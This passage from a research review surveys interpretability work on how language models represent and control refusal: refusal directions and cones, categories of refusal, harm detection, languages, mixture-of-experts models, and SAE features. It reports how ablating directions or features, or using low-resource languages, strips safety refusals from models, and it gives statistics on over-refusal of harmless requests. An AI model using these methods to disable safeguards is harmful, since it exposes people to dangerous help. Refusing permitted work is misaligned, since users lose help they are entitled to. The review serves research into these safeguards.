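A two-dimensional example shows how several directions can each be enough to control refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two components of an activation add up to more than 3. A typical harmful request has the activation (2, 2) and a typical harmless one has (0, 0). The difference-in-means direction is the diagonal, and removing it from the harmful request leaves (0, 0), so the model answers. Removing only the horizontal component leaves (0, 2), which adds up to 2, so the model also answers. Removing the vertical component, or the component along any direction between the two, has the same effect. Adding a vector of length 4 in any of these directions to the harmless activation brings the sum to at least 4, so the model refuses. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would be right that it controls refusal but would miss the infinitely many other directions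 that also do.

The region between the horizontal and vertical directions is a simple concept cone. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a cone of *N* dimensions by *N* mutually perpendicular directions *b*. It contains every direction of the form

*r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it*

A cone is a refusal cone only if every direction in it passes both causal tests. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative coefficient would push against refusal.

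Averaging over prompts gives one direction at a time, so Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to search for cones. They started from random perpendicular directions and used gradients to adjust them until the directions, and random mixtures of them, controlled refusal while leaving replies to harmless prompts largely unchanged. They then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and tested each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became much weaker, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, perhaps because their activations are longer, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

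A model can have a cone of refusal directions but only one mechanism for refusing. The invented model has a two-dimensional cone, yet it makes its decision from one sum. Even perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves the other unchanged in that activation, but later layers can compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

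They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer examined. The search found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each affected refusal far more than random directions did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect of removing them together grew with each direction added, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that those directions, unlike the independent ones, were copies of one signal.

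An optimized direction may be one that the model never normally uses, so Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of the independent directions. They found that changing only the prompt could weaken it, which means inputs can at least affect it. However, they optimized all the directions toward the same example replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. This may have made the directions more alike than they needed to be.

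The difference-in-means direction also affects more than refusal. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing an optimized direction, which the researchers had trained to leave other behavior unchanged, lowered the score only to 51.4.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these experiments treat refusal as one behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 11 categories, using prompts from four public benchmarks. Six categories concern safety or policy: general safety, a second set of safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. In four others, which are unrelated to harm, the request is incomplete, has no definite answer, needs an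 ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body and a past. The last category is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request that looks harmful.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen), Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each category of refusal, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that did not. In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model could not carry out or could not understand. Safety prompts from a benchmark made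 up mostly of non-safety requests joined the safety group, so the grouping did not simply follow the benchmarks.

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so these directions are clearly different, but they still overlap a great deal, since unrelated directions in this space have cosines near zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method. Ten of the 11 categories used harmless prompts from the same pool, so anything peculiar to those prompts affected all ten directions.

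Although the directions differed in angle, steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 that did not. At the highest strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both kinds, so lower strengths are more useful for comparing them. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for help with crimes produced almost the same rates, 98% and 66%, at a strength of 30. The two directions needed different strengths but gave nearly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made Qwen refuse only about half of each set.

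The kind of refusal did change with the direction. When Gemma was steered with the direction for treating the model as a person and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that it was not a person and could not steal anything. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 steered replies per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the direction for treating the model as a person led to replies about the model's limitations in every case, while the direction for inappropriate topics led to replies about safety or ethics in every case. The pattern was looser elsewhere. In both Llama and Qwen, safety was the most common reason given with the direction for treating the model as a person.

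Removing directions exposed larger differences between categories. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four non-safety categories. In another test, on a pool of refused prompts from all 11 categories, removing the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. These low figures seem inconsistent with the collapse in the first test, because about 65% of the pool came from the safety group. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1%, respectively. It is therefore uncertain how much refusal survives when one category's direction is removed, but both tests indicate that such a direction misses refusals of other kinds.

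Joad and colleagues also used SAEs to examine in more detail what the categories share. At each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The rest appeared in fewer lists, and some matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. However, the lists are long enough that features near the bottom may hardly distinguish refusal from compliance, and the shared pool of harmless prompts again makes overlap more likely. In the steering experiments, averaging the directions of just the top ten features for a category increased refusals in much the same way as the difference-in-means direction did, while random sets of ten had weaker and less regular effects.

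### How one control can serve many representations

It may seem odd that 11 different directions can work like one control. Simple geometry accounts for most of it. Suppose that each category *i* has the direction

*vᵢ = 0.71u + 0.71sᵢ*

where *u* is common to all the categories and *sᵢ* is specific to one of them, with *u* and all the *s* directions perpendicular to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, as in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Suppose also that later layers decide whether to refuse from the component along *u* and use the specific components to decide what the refusal says.

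Adding one unit of any *vᵢ* raises the component along *u* by 0.71, so all the directions change the refusal rate in the same way, though the wording differs. If one category's direction had a smaller share of *u*, more of it would have to be added to reach the same refusal rate, as was the case in Gemma with the direction for treating the model as a person.

Removal works differently. A request from category *j* with the activation 10*vⱼ* has a component of 7.1 along *u*. Removing *vⱼ* takes that component to zero, but removing the direction of another category only halves it, to about 3.5. The model still refuses if what remains is above its threshold. That will be true for only some requests, which fits the partial refusal that remained in the non-safety categories. The average of 11 such directions has a cosine of 0.96 with *u*, because the common part adds up while the specific parts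 are spread over many dimensions. That would explain why a direction computed from all the categories reversed refusals that a direction from one category did not.

Real models are less regular than this. The safety categories have more in common with one another than with the other categories, and the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found suggest that later layers read more than one common component. Still, the geometry shows that the findings about control and the findings about representation are compatible. Steering experiments measure only the choice between refusing and answering, and any set of directions will look alike if researchers compare them only by their effect on that choice.

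Over-refusal fits the single-direction account least well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares how widely activations spread when a model refuses harmful requests and when it mistakenly refuses harmless ones. It counts the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, needed to account for 80% of the variance. The count was substantially higher for mistaken refusals through the middle layers. The variety of the prompts could explain part of that spread, since variance in activations is not the same as the number of directions a decision uses. But the result does suggest that removing one direction would be a poor way to fix over-refusal.

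Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless prompts alone, by subtracting the average for those Gemma answered from the average for those it refused. The average cosine between this direction and the usual refusal direction was about 0.10, although it rose to 0.39 when they took the usual direction from another benchmark. The two should be much more similar if the usual direction represented refusal itself. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests seems to account for much of what researchers have called the refusal direction.

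### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, set out to distinguish harmfulness from refusal using naturally occurring mismatches: harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because chat models add formatting tokens after each request.

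At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse, so the same request lay closer to the harmless requests that the model accepted. The model apparently represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. Some prompts designed to get around refusal similarly suppressed the signal for refusal while the signal for harm stayed strong.

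Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The unsteered models answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

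The first of these results is the stronger evidence. If the harmfulness direction only pushed models toward refusing, it would have favored "No", but it did the opposite. The second result is harder to interpret because models also use "No" to refuse. A reader raised this in a comment on the researchers' online post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. They expected that models not told to choose between two words would give a mixture of answers and outright refusals. The experiment therefore shows that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal direction. It does not show whether steering toward refusal also changes the model's assessment of harm, because a push toward "No" could hide such a change.

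These findings are also in some tension with those of Joad and colleagues, who took their activations from a formatting token just before the reply. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there should reflect refusal more than harm, so refused harmless prompts should resemble refused harmful ones. In Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma, they mostly did not. But Zhao and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models, and the token at which activations shift from reflecting harm to reflecting refusal may differ between model families.

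The harm signal has several parts. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied from one type of risk to another, while refusal directions were more uniform. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of how Olmo 3 7B changed over its training, similarly reports that subcategories of harm occupy a shared space without converging on one direction. Plausibly, many assessments of harm feed into fewer refusal signals. Training can alter this link. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the reply.

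### Refusal in other languages

The direction that controls refusal in one language may also control it in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. A direction computed from English prompts controlled refusal in the other languages, as did directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction made models comply with about 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

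Although the languages shared a refusal direction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues trace the gap to how far apart the model places harmful and harmless prompts. On their measure of this separation, where higher is better, Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German. The score is an imperfect guide to behavior, since Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, despite its high compliance rate. Still, a model can use the same refusal direction in two languages but place harmful requests much less far along it in one of them.

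Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Such high starting points make raw results misleading, because a model that already complies with 92% of requests will still look compliant after an edit that does nothing. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each edit used up:

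*Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)*

Removing the English or Belarusian direction achieved 56% to 100% of the possible effect in most languages. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no useful effect even in its own language, where Δ was −1.30 and 0.00, respectively. This is roughly what one would expect from the method, because if a model hardly ever refuses in Tajik, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless Tajik prompts contains little refusal signal to extract.

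Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72% (Δ = 0.63), although Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. The Tajik estimate seems to retain some of the common direction, even though it has no visible effect in Tajik.

Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many requests in these languages, but without this intervention its activations don't move far enough along the English direction to trigger refusal. The remaining compliance suggests that the direction also has less control over refusal in these languages than in English. Ivanova found that the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially from the English one, while the Belarusian direction stayed close to it.

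### Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the multi-layer perceptron in each layer is a set of smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token. Refusal in these models might be concentrated in one or two experts, which would be a different kind of concentration from a direction in the residual stream.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) steered refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. A single direction from the residual stream worked in all three, so dividing a model into experts did not prevent one direction from controlling refusal. A direction from one expert's output recovered 78% of the residual-stream direction's effect on average when the researchers chose the best expert and place. At the place where the residual-stream direction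 worked best, one expert recovered only 54%. The rest of the signal there presumably came from attention, other experts and earlier layers.

Marbut and colleagues computed the directions by sending every token through each expert, including tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere, so the 78% doesn't measure the share of refusal that one expert normally carries. A high figure shows that one expert's output can contain much of a usable refusal direction, and several experts might contain much the same one.

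Other researchers had looked for "safety experts" by counting which experts a router chooses more often for harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that these counts were a poor guide to which experts yielded effective directions. *RARE* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its experiments, routing changed much less between a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request than it did between different requests. Translation, coding and harmful requests each had their own routing patterns, which barely changed when the researchers added text that induced a refusal. The router may therefore choose an expert more often for harmful prompts because of their subject, rather than because the model refuses them.

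*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages, and compared English with five of the Indian languages. At layer 11, near the middle of the model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in all six languages, with an average cosine of 0.90 between English and the others. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to this direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. This change was small in the early layers and about six times as large at the last layer as at layer 11.

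The two are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during a single pass through the network, its effect on refusal words faded within about two layers. When they added it again for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size reversed about 13%. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a small push toward recognizing harm can apparently build up over many tokens. The direction computed from refused and accepted replies controlled refusal in at most one of five trials. The test was very small, but its result is the opposite of what the name "refusal direction" suggests.

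Kompella and Mahajan also found that the experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped substantially in the middle of the model but hardly at all by the end. The overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.03, where 1 is complete overlap. They propose that the model detects harm in the same way across languages but uses different experts in each language to turn that detection into a refusal, so refusal can fail in one language alone. Wang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Both explanations could be true, and in Sarvam-30B too the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was larger in English than in the other languages.

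At the last layer of Sarvam-30B, the experts contributed strongly toward refusal and attention contributed almost as strongly against it (an estimated +9.5 and −8.9). Halving attention's output at that layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had accepted. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, showed a similar opposition, though the opposing contributions came from different layers. The researchers did not test whether refusal in that model builds up during generation.

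### What "single direction" can mean

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction holds up well as a claim about control. In many open chat models, researchers can change how often the model refuses by intervening on one direction. This works across a broad range of requests, and usually across the languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Each such result applies to a particular model and set of requests, and does not show that the direction is unique or that it represents only refusal. Results from Sarvam-30B suggest that the claim may also need restating for models that reason at length before answering, where intervening on the detection of harm may work best.

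Models do not represent refusal as a single direction, at least in the cases researchers have examined closely. Directions differ between kinds of refusal, the same model can have several nearly independent ones, and the assessment of harm is at least partly separate from the choice to refuse. Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A single direction could become a poorer description as models grow, since larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

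A single direction can combine many features, so finding one doesn't show that refusal depends on only a few. About 880 features were common to all 11 categories, but Joad and colleagues ranked them by how often they were active and did not measure how much each contributed to the decision, so the count doesn't show how many matter. Ten were enough to steer the model, so a small number might account for most of the decision.

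## Can one sparse-autoencoder feature decide whether a model answers?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic assembled 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each one twice, once on its own and once after a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Haiku answered all of the plain questions correctly. With the harmful intent added, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, and negative steering on a single feature brought it back to 93%. Haiku had missed 67 questions before steering, and steering produced a net gain of about 58 correct answers.

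Haiku still chose a letter in these tests, so it did not openly refuse. Its score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, while a model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to 0%. The stated intent therefore made Haiku's answers almost unrelated to the truth, rather than consistently false. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

### How attention selects an answer

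The explanation depends on how attention works. An attention head gives a score to each token it could copy from and copies mostly from the tokens with the highest scores. If *h* is the activation at the token that receives the information (the query) and *k* is the activation at a token that might supply it (the key), the score is

*score = h · Wk*

where *W* is a matrix of learned weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each activation as a sum of features and multiply out. Suppose the query has features with strengths *xᵢ* and directions *aᵢ*, and the key has features with strengths *yⱼ* and directions *bⱼ*. Leaving aside constants and reconstruction error, the score is then a sum with one term for each pair of features:

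*score = Σ xᵢyⱼ (aᵢ · Wbⱼ)*

A positive term raises the head's attention to that key, and a negative term lowers it.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945, and a feature at the end of the prompt represented the need for a multiple-choice answer. The two features interacted positively, so a fairly small group of attention heads attended to the 1945 option and copied its letter forward. When they weakened the correct-answer feature on 1945 and strengthened it on another option, Haiku's answer shifted.

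Harm pressure must have disrupted this process by affecting attention. The correct-answer feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the stated intent rarely changed which option Haiku represented as correct. In many cases, the answer-selecting heads were already attending to the wrong option, so those errors didn't come from a late layer reversing a correct choice.

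The Anthropic researchers traced it to a feature they named "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. On the query side of the answer-selecting heads, it interacted negatively with harm-detection features on the options. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. A large dictionary contains many pairs that extreme by chance, so the figure matters mainly because both features were active on these prompts. Refuse-and-redirect had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature, so it lowers attention to options that seem harmful, whether or not they are correct.

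Steering the refuse-and-redirect feature only in the query inputs of certain middle-layer attention heads had the same effect as steering it everywhere. This is good evidence that the feature works through those heads rather than by disturbing the model generally. Once the refuse-and-redirect feature no longer interfered, attention shifted back to the correct option, which the correct-answer feature had continued to mark.

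### Harm detection and the gate

Weakening harm detection on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, although it should have if one feature also carried that detection. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong answer worked better, raising accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at more layers, and earlier ones, than for refuse-and-redirect.

Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose being correct adds 3 to an option's score, and refuse-and-redirect subtracts 1 for every unit of harm the model detects in the option. The correct answer has 6 units of harm, spread over six features, because it would help someone act on the stated intent. The wrong answer has 1 unit.

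| Condition | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 0 | Correct |
| Harmful intent | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Wrong |
| Refuse-and-redirect switched off | 3 | 0 | Correct |
| One harm feature removed from correct answer | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Wrong |
| 4 units of harm added to wrong answer | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | Correct |

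Removing one harm feature takes away only what that feature supplied, while a researcher can add as much harm as necessary to the other option. The example is too simple in one respect, since negative steering can push a feature below zero and remove more than it supplied. But the researchers similarly suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers before it reaches refuse-and-redirect, so suppressing it may require weakening several features at once. They also found that the reconstruction error interacts with refuse-and-redirect in ways they had not yet characterized, so some of the harm signal may lie outside the features they could name.

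On this reading, many features detect harm, and a single gate withholds the answer based on their output. How concentrated the decision looks therefore depends on where researchers measure it. Ablating harm-detection features one at a time would suggest that the decision is spread over many features, while steering the refuse-and-redirect feature suggests that it depends on one.

### How far the mechanism extends

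The evidence comes from one model and one question format, and the Anthropic researchers ask readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They took features from a crosscoder, which is related to an SAE but can have features that each span several layers.

There are hints of the same mechanism elsewhere. When users describe medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, Haiku typically sends them to a doctor. A feature for listed symptoms also interacts negatively with refuse-and-redirect, and the model attends little to the symptoms by default. The pattern is similar when a user requests a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a legitimate one. The base model, which is Haiku before it was trained to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful intent. Later training must therefore have produced the behavior, though possibly by repurposing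 an existing feature.

Blocking the answer-selecting heads could also affect much more than multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, including the label in a sentiment task and parts of a two-speaker dialogue. Luger, Kamath and colleagues think these are all the same general behavior but are not fully convinced.

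The role of the correct-answer feature is less certain. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model cannot mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, because information only flows forward through the text. Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.8% of a set of science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most in both cases. Those heads could be using different information in each order, so this does not rule out a correct-answer feature when the question comes first, but it suggests that the feature is only part of how models answer such questions. The objection applies less to the account of refuse-and-redirect, because that feature acts on signs of harm rather than correctness.

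### Searching for sets of refusal features

In open-weight models, researchers have looked for the features behind outright refusals and usually found several. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful prompt, they took the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the model's refusal direction, ranked them by attribution, and kept the top 20. Reversing the sign of those 20 features was effective at making the models comply. In Gemma, they also tripled the features' magnitude, which is a much stronger intervention than ablation.

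They then repeated the search for seven categories of harm, choosing one set of features per category. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Reversing these shared features produced more harmful replies than reversing the features specific to a category, even on prompts from that category. In Llama, reversing only the category-specific features did little.

The category-specific features still mattered because they influenced the shared ones. Reversing them lowered the activity of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while random sets of features 100 times as large lowered it by 5% and 19%. Reversing them also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

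This resembles the arrangement in Haiku, with features for particular harms feeding into a small shared group that controls refusal. The group has seven or ten features instead of one, but the difference may come partly from the type of dictionary. Yeo and colleagues used a separate SAE for each layer, so a signal that persists through several layers can appear as several features, while a crosscoder can represent it as one. The search also considered only features close to the refusal direction, so it would have missed any that work in another way. Even so, the group is far smaller than the roughly 880 shared features that Joad and colleagues selected by activity alone.

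Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched more widely in the same two models. They used 861 harmful prompts and set features to zero instead of reversing them. They again started from features close to the refusal direction, ablated them in random blocks of five, and kept a block only if ablating it substantially changed the probability of "I". To reduce the role of chance, they ran the search three times and kept only the features that survived every run.

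Ablating the resulting sets raised Llama's compliance from 71 of the 861 prompts (8%) to 70%, and Gemma's from four prompts (0.5%) to 33%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no new harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma. The effect therefore depends heavily on which features are ablated, although ablating even the full sets left most of Gemma's refusals in place.

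Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. These totals are upper limits on how many features any one refusal requires, since different prompts can require different ones. They are also weak evidence about which model has the more concentrated mechanism, because the search in Llama began with only ten features per layer, since removing more made its replies incoherent, while the search in Gemma could begin with up to 200. Testing features in blocks can also keep some that contribute nothing but were grouped with one that does.

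### Backup features

In these sets, 77 of the 110 Llama features and 1,656 of the 2,538 Gemma features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to be necessary. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing, so Prakash and colleagues left these features out and repeated the ablation. The number of harmful replies fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

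The likely explanation is that some features stay inactive until others are ablated. Ablating the active features changes the activations in later layers, which turns on the inactive ones, and the model still refuses unless the researcher suppresses those too. GPT-2's backup attention heads compensate in the same way.

However, some of the apparent backup in Llama may be a side effect of disturbing an unusual token that many later computations rely on, rather than a second safeguard. Of the silent features that switched on in Llama, 74% did so on the formatting tokens around the request, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. Because that marker comes before all other text, its activation cannot contain any information about whether the request is harmful, and it can change only because the ablation edits the marker itself. Yeo and colleagues left this token out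 of their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative.

The case is stronger in Gemma, where the silent features switched on across many kinds of token. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened these features on the opening marker and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma generated a reply that described meditation as potentially harmful. At higher strengths, it generated refusals that described meditation as illegal. The same test in Llama produced garbled replies containing the word "no", but no clear refusals.

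Prakash and colleagues replaced the inactive features with active ones that seemed to interact with the original set. The revised sets made Llama comply with 57% of the prompts and Gemma with 31%. In Llama, removing only the new features was enough to produce compliance in 330 of 372 cases. It also switched off some of the original features and weakened the rest by 81%, so the two groups are probably connected parts of one process rather than separate routes to refusal. In Gemma, removing only the new features worked in just eight cases.

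Haiku's attention heads can compensate for one another too. To stop the model from completing an aunt's name that appeared earlier in the text, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Weakening a single feature that many heads read can avoid this problem because it affects all those heads at once. That may be why steering refuse-and-redirect worked so well in Haiku.

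### Features that tip a borderline request

A feature can also push a model into refusing something it would otherwise answer. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study posted on a forum. They measured the component of the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, then computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. For each SAE feature, they took the dot product of this gradient with the feature's direction and summed the results over the prompt's tokens. A high total means strengthening the feature should move the model toward refusal.

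They wrote three prompts that the model answered but that seemed close to the boundary between answering and refusing: how to hug a person, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. For the hugging prompt, the top feature represented sexual content. Adding it to the prompt tokens, at the highest strength seen in ordinary text, made Gemma refuse to produce sexually explicit material. An infectious-disease feature made it refuse and mention a dangerous pathogen, and a feature for scams made it say that it would not explain how to scam people. Features with strongly negative totals on the hugging prompt represented friendly gestures and farewells.

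These reasons are weak evidence that the added feature changed how the model interpreted the request. A reader of the post argued that models often commit to refusing first and write the justification afterward. The gradients and steering tests are stronger evidence about what caused the refusal, since the top features moved activations along the refusal direction considerably more than randomly chosen features did.

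Lee and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which the model was close to switching between answering and refusing, where many features can each reverse the decision on their own. They also picked layer 5 arbitrarily. Their results therefore show that features for many different topics can influence refusal, but not that one such feature usually decides whether the model answers.

Reducing over-refusal is a natural use for this kind of intervention. In the workshop paper *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025) added individual SAE features to Llama 3.1 8B and scored its replies for harmful content and over-refusal. They sorted the features into three types. Refusal triggers, which often concerned politics, blame or other sensitive topics, made the model decline more harmless requests. Harmful-compliance features, such as those for emotional symbols or non-English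 characters, made it more likely to help with dangerous requests. Safe-compliance features, many of which related to sentence structure, kept both harmful content and over-refusal low.

The abstract of *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that adding one safe-compliance feature reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and outperformed earlier methods based on ordinary directions. One of those earlier methods, from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), removes a single direction so that a model will answer harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Strengthening refusal features to make a model safer seems harder, since *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports broad losses of ability.

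A feature for sentence structure probably doesn't encode whether a request is safe. Deng and colleagues tested many features and kept those with useful effects, so a feature can work well for steering the model even if it plays no part in mistaken refusals. To show that one feature causes over-refusal, researchers would have to remove a feature that is already active on the mistakenly refused prompts and see whether the model then answers.

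### The first word and the rest of the reply

Haiku's multiple-choice answers are single letters, so a feature that controls one token controls the whole decision. In a longer reply, the model can change course after the first token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly instead of refusing. The model's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and one of its 32,768 SAE features favored the word "as". Adding this feature once, just before the reply began, changed the most likely first word to a refusal opener on all 30 questions.

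Only about a third of the replies turned into full refusals. In the others, the model began as if to refuse and then answered. Kazei got about the same rate by forcing the model to start with the opening words, without changing its activations, so the feature's influence seems to end with the first word. The feature produced that word every time, but this is less impressive because Kazei added it after the last layer, where a direction that favors a particular token can always produce that token.

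Kazei also steered the model away from refusal, using a probe's direction instead of the SAE feature. At the strongest setting, 77% of earlier refusals became wrong answers, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Steering suppressed refusals but did not supply the facts the model lacked. In the harm-pressure experiment, by contrast, Haiku already represented the correct answer, so removing the interference was enough to recover it.

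Features earlier in a network can have a deeper effect on whether a model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes SAE features that detect whether a model recognizes a person, film or other named thing. Steering them made a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it did not. These features disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the named thing to the end of the prompt. Refuse-and-redirect has a similar effect in Haiku, where the model also fails to retrieve an answer it has already represented. The SAEs came from the base model, but their features still controlled refusal in the chat model, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

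## Can one feature turn a model toward harmful behavior?

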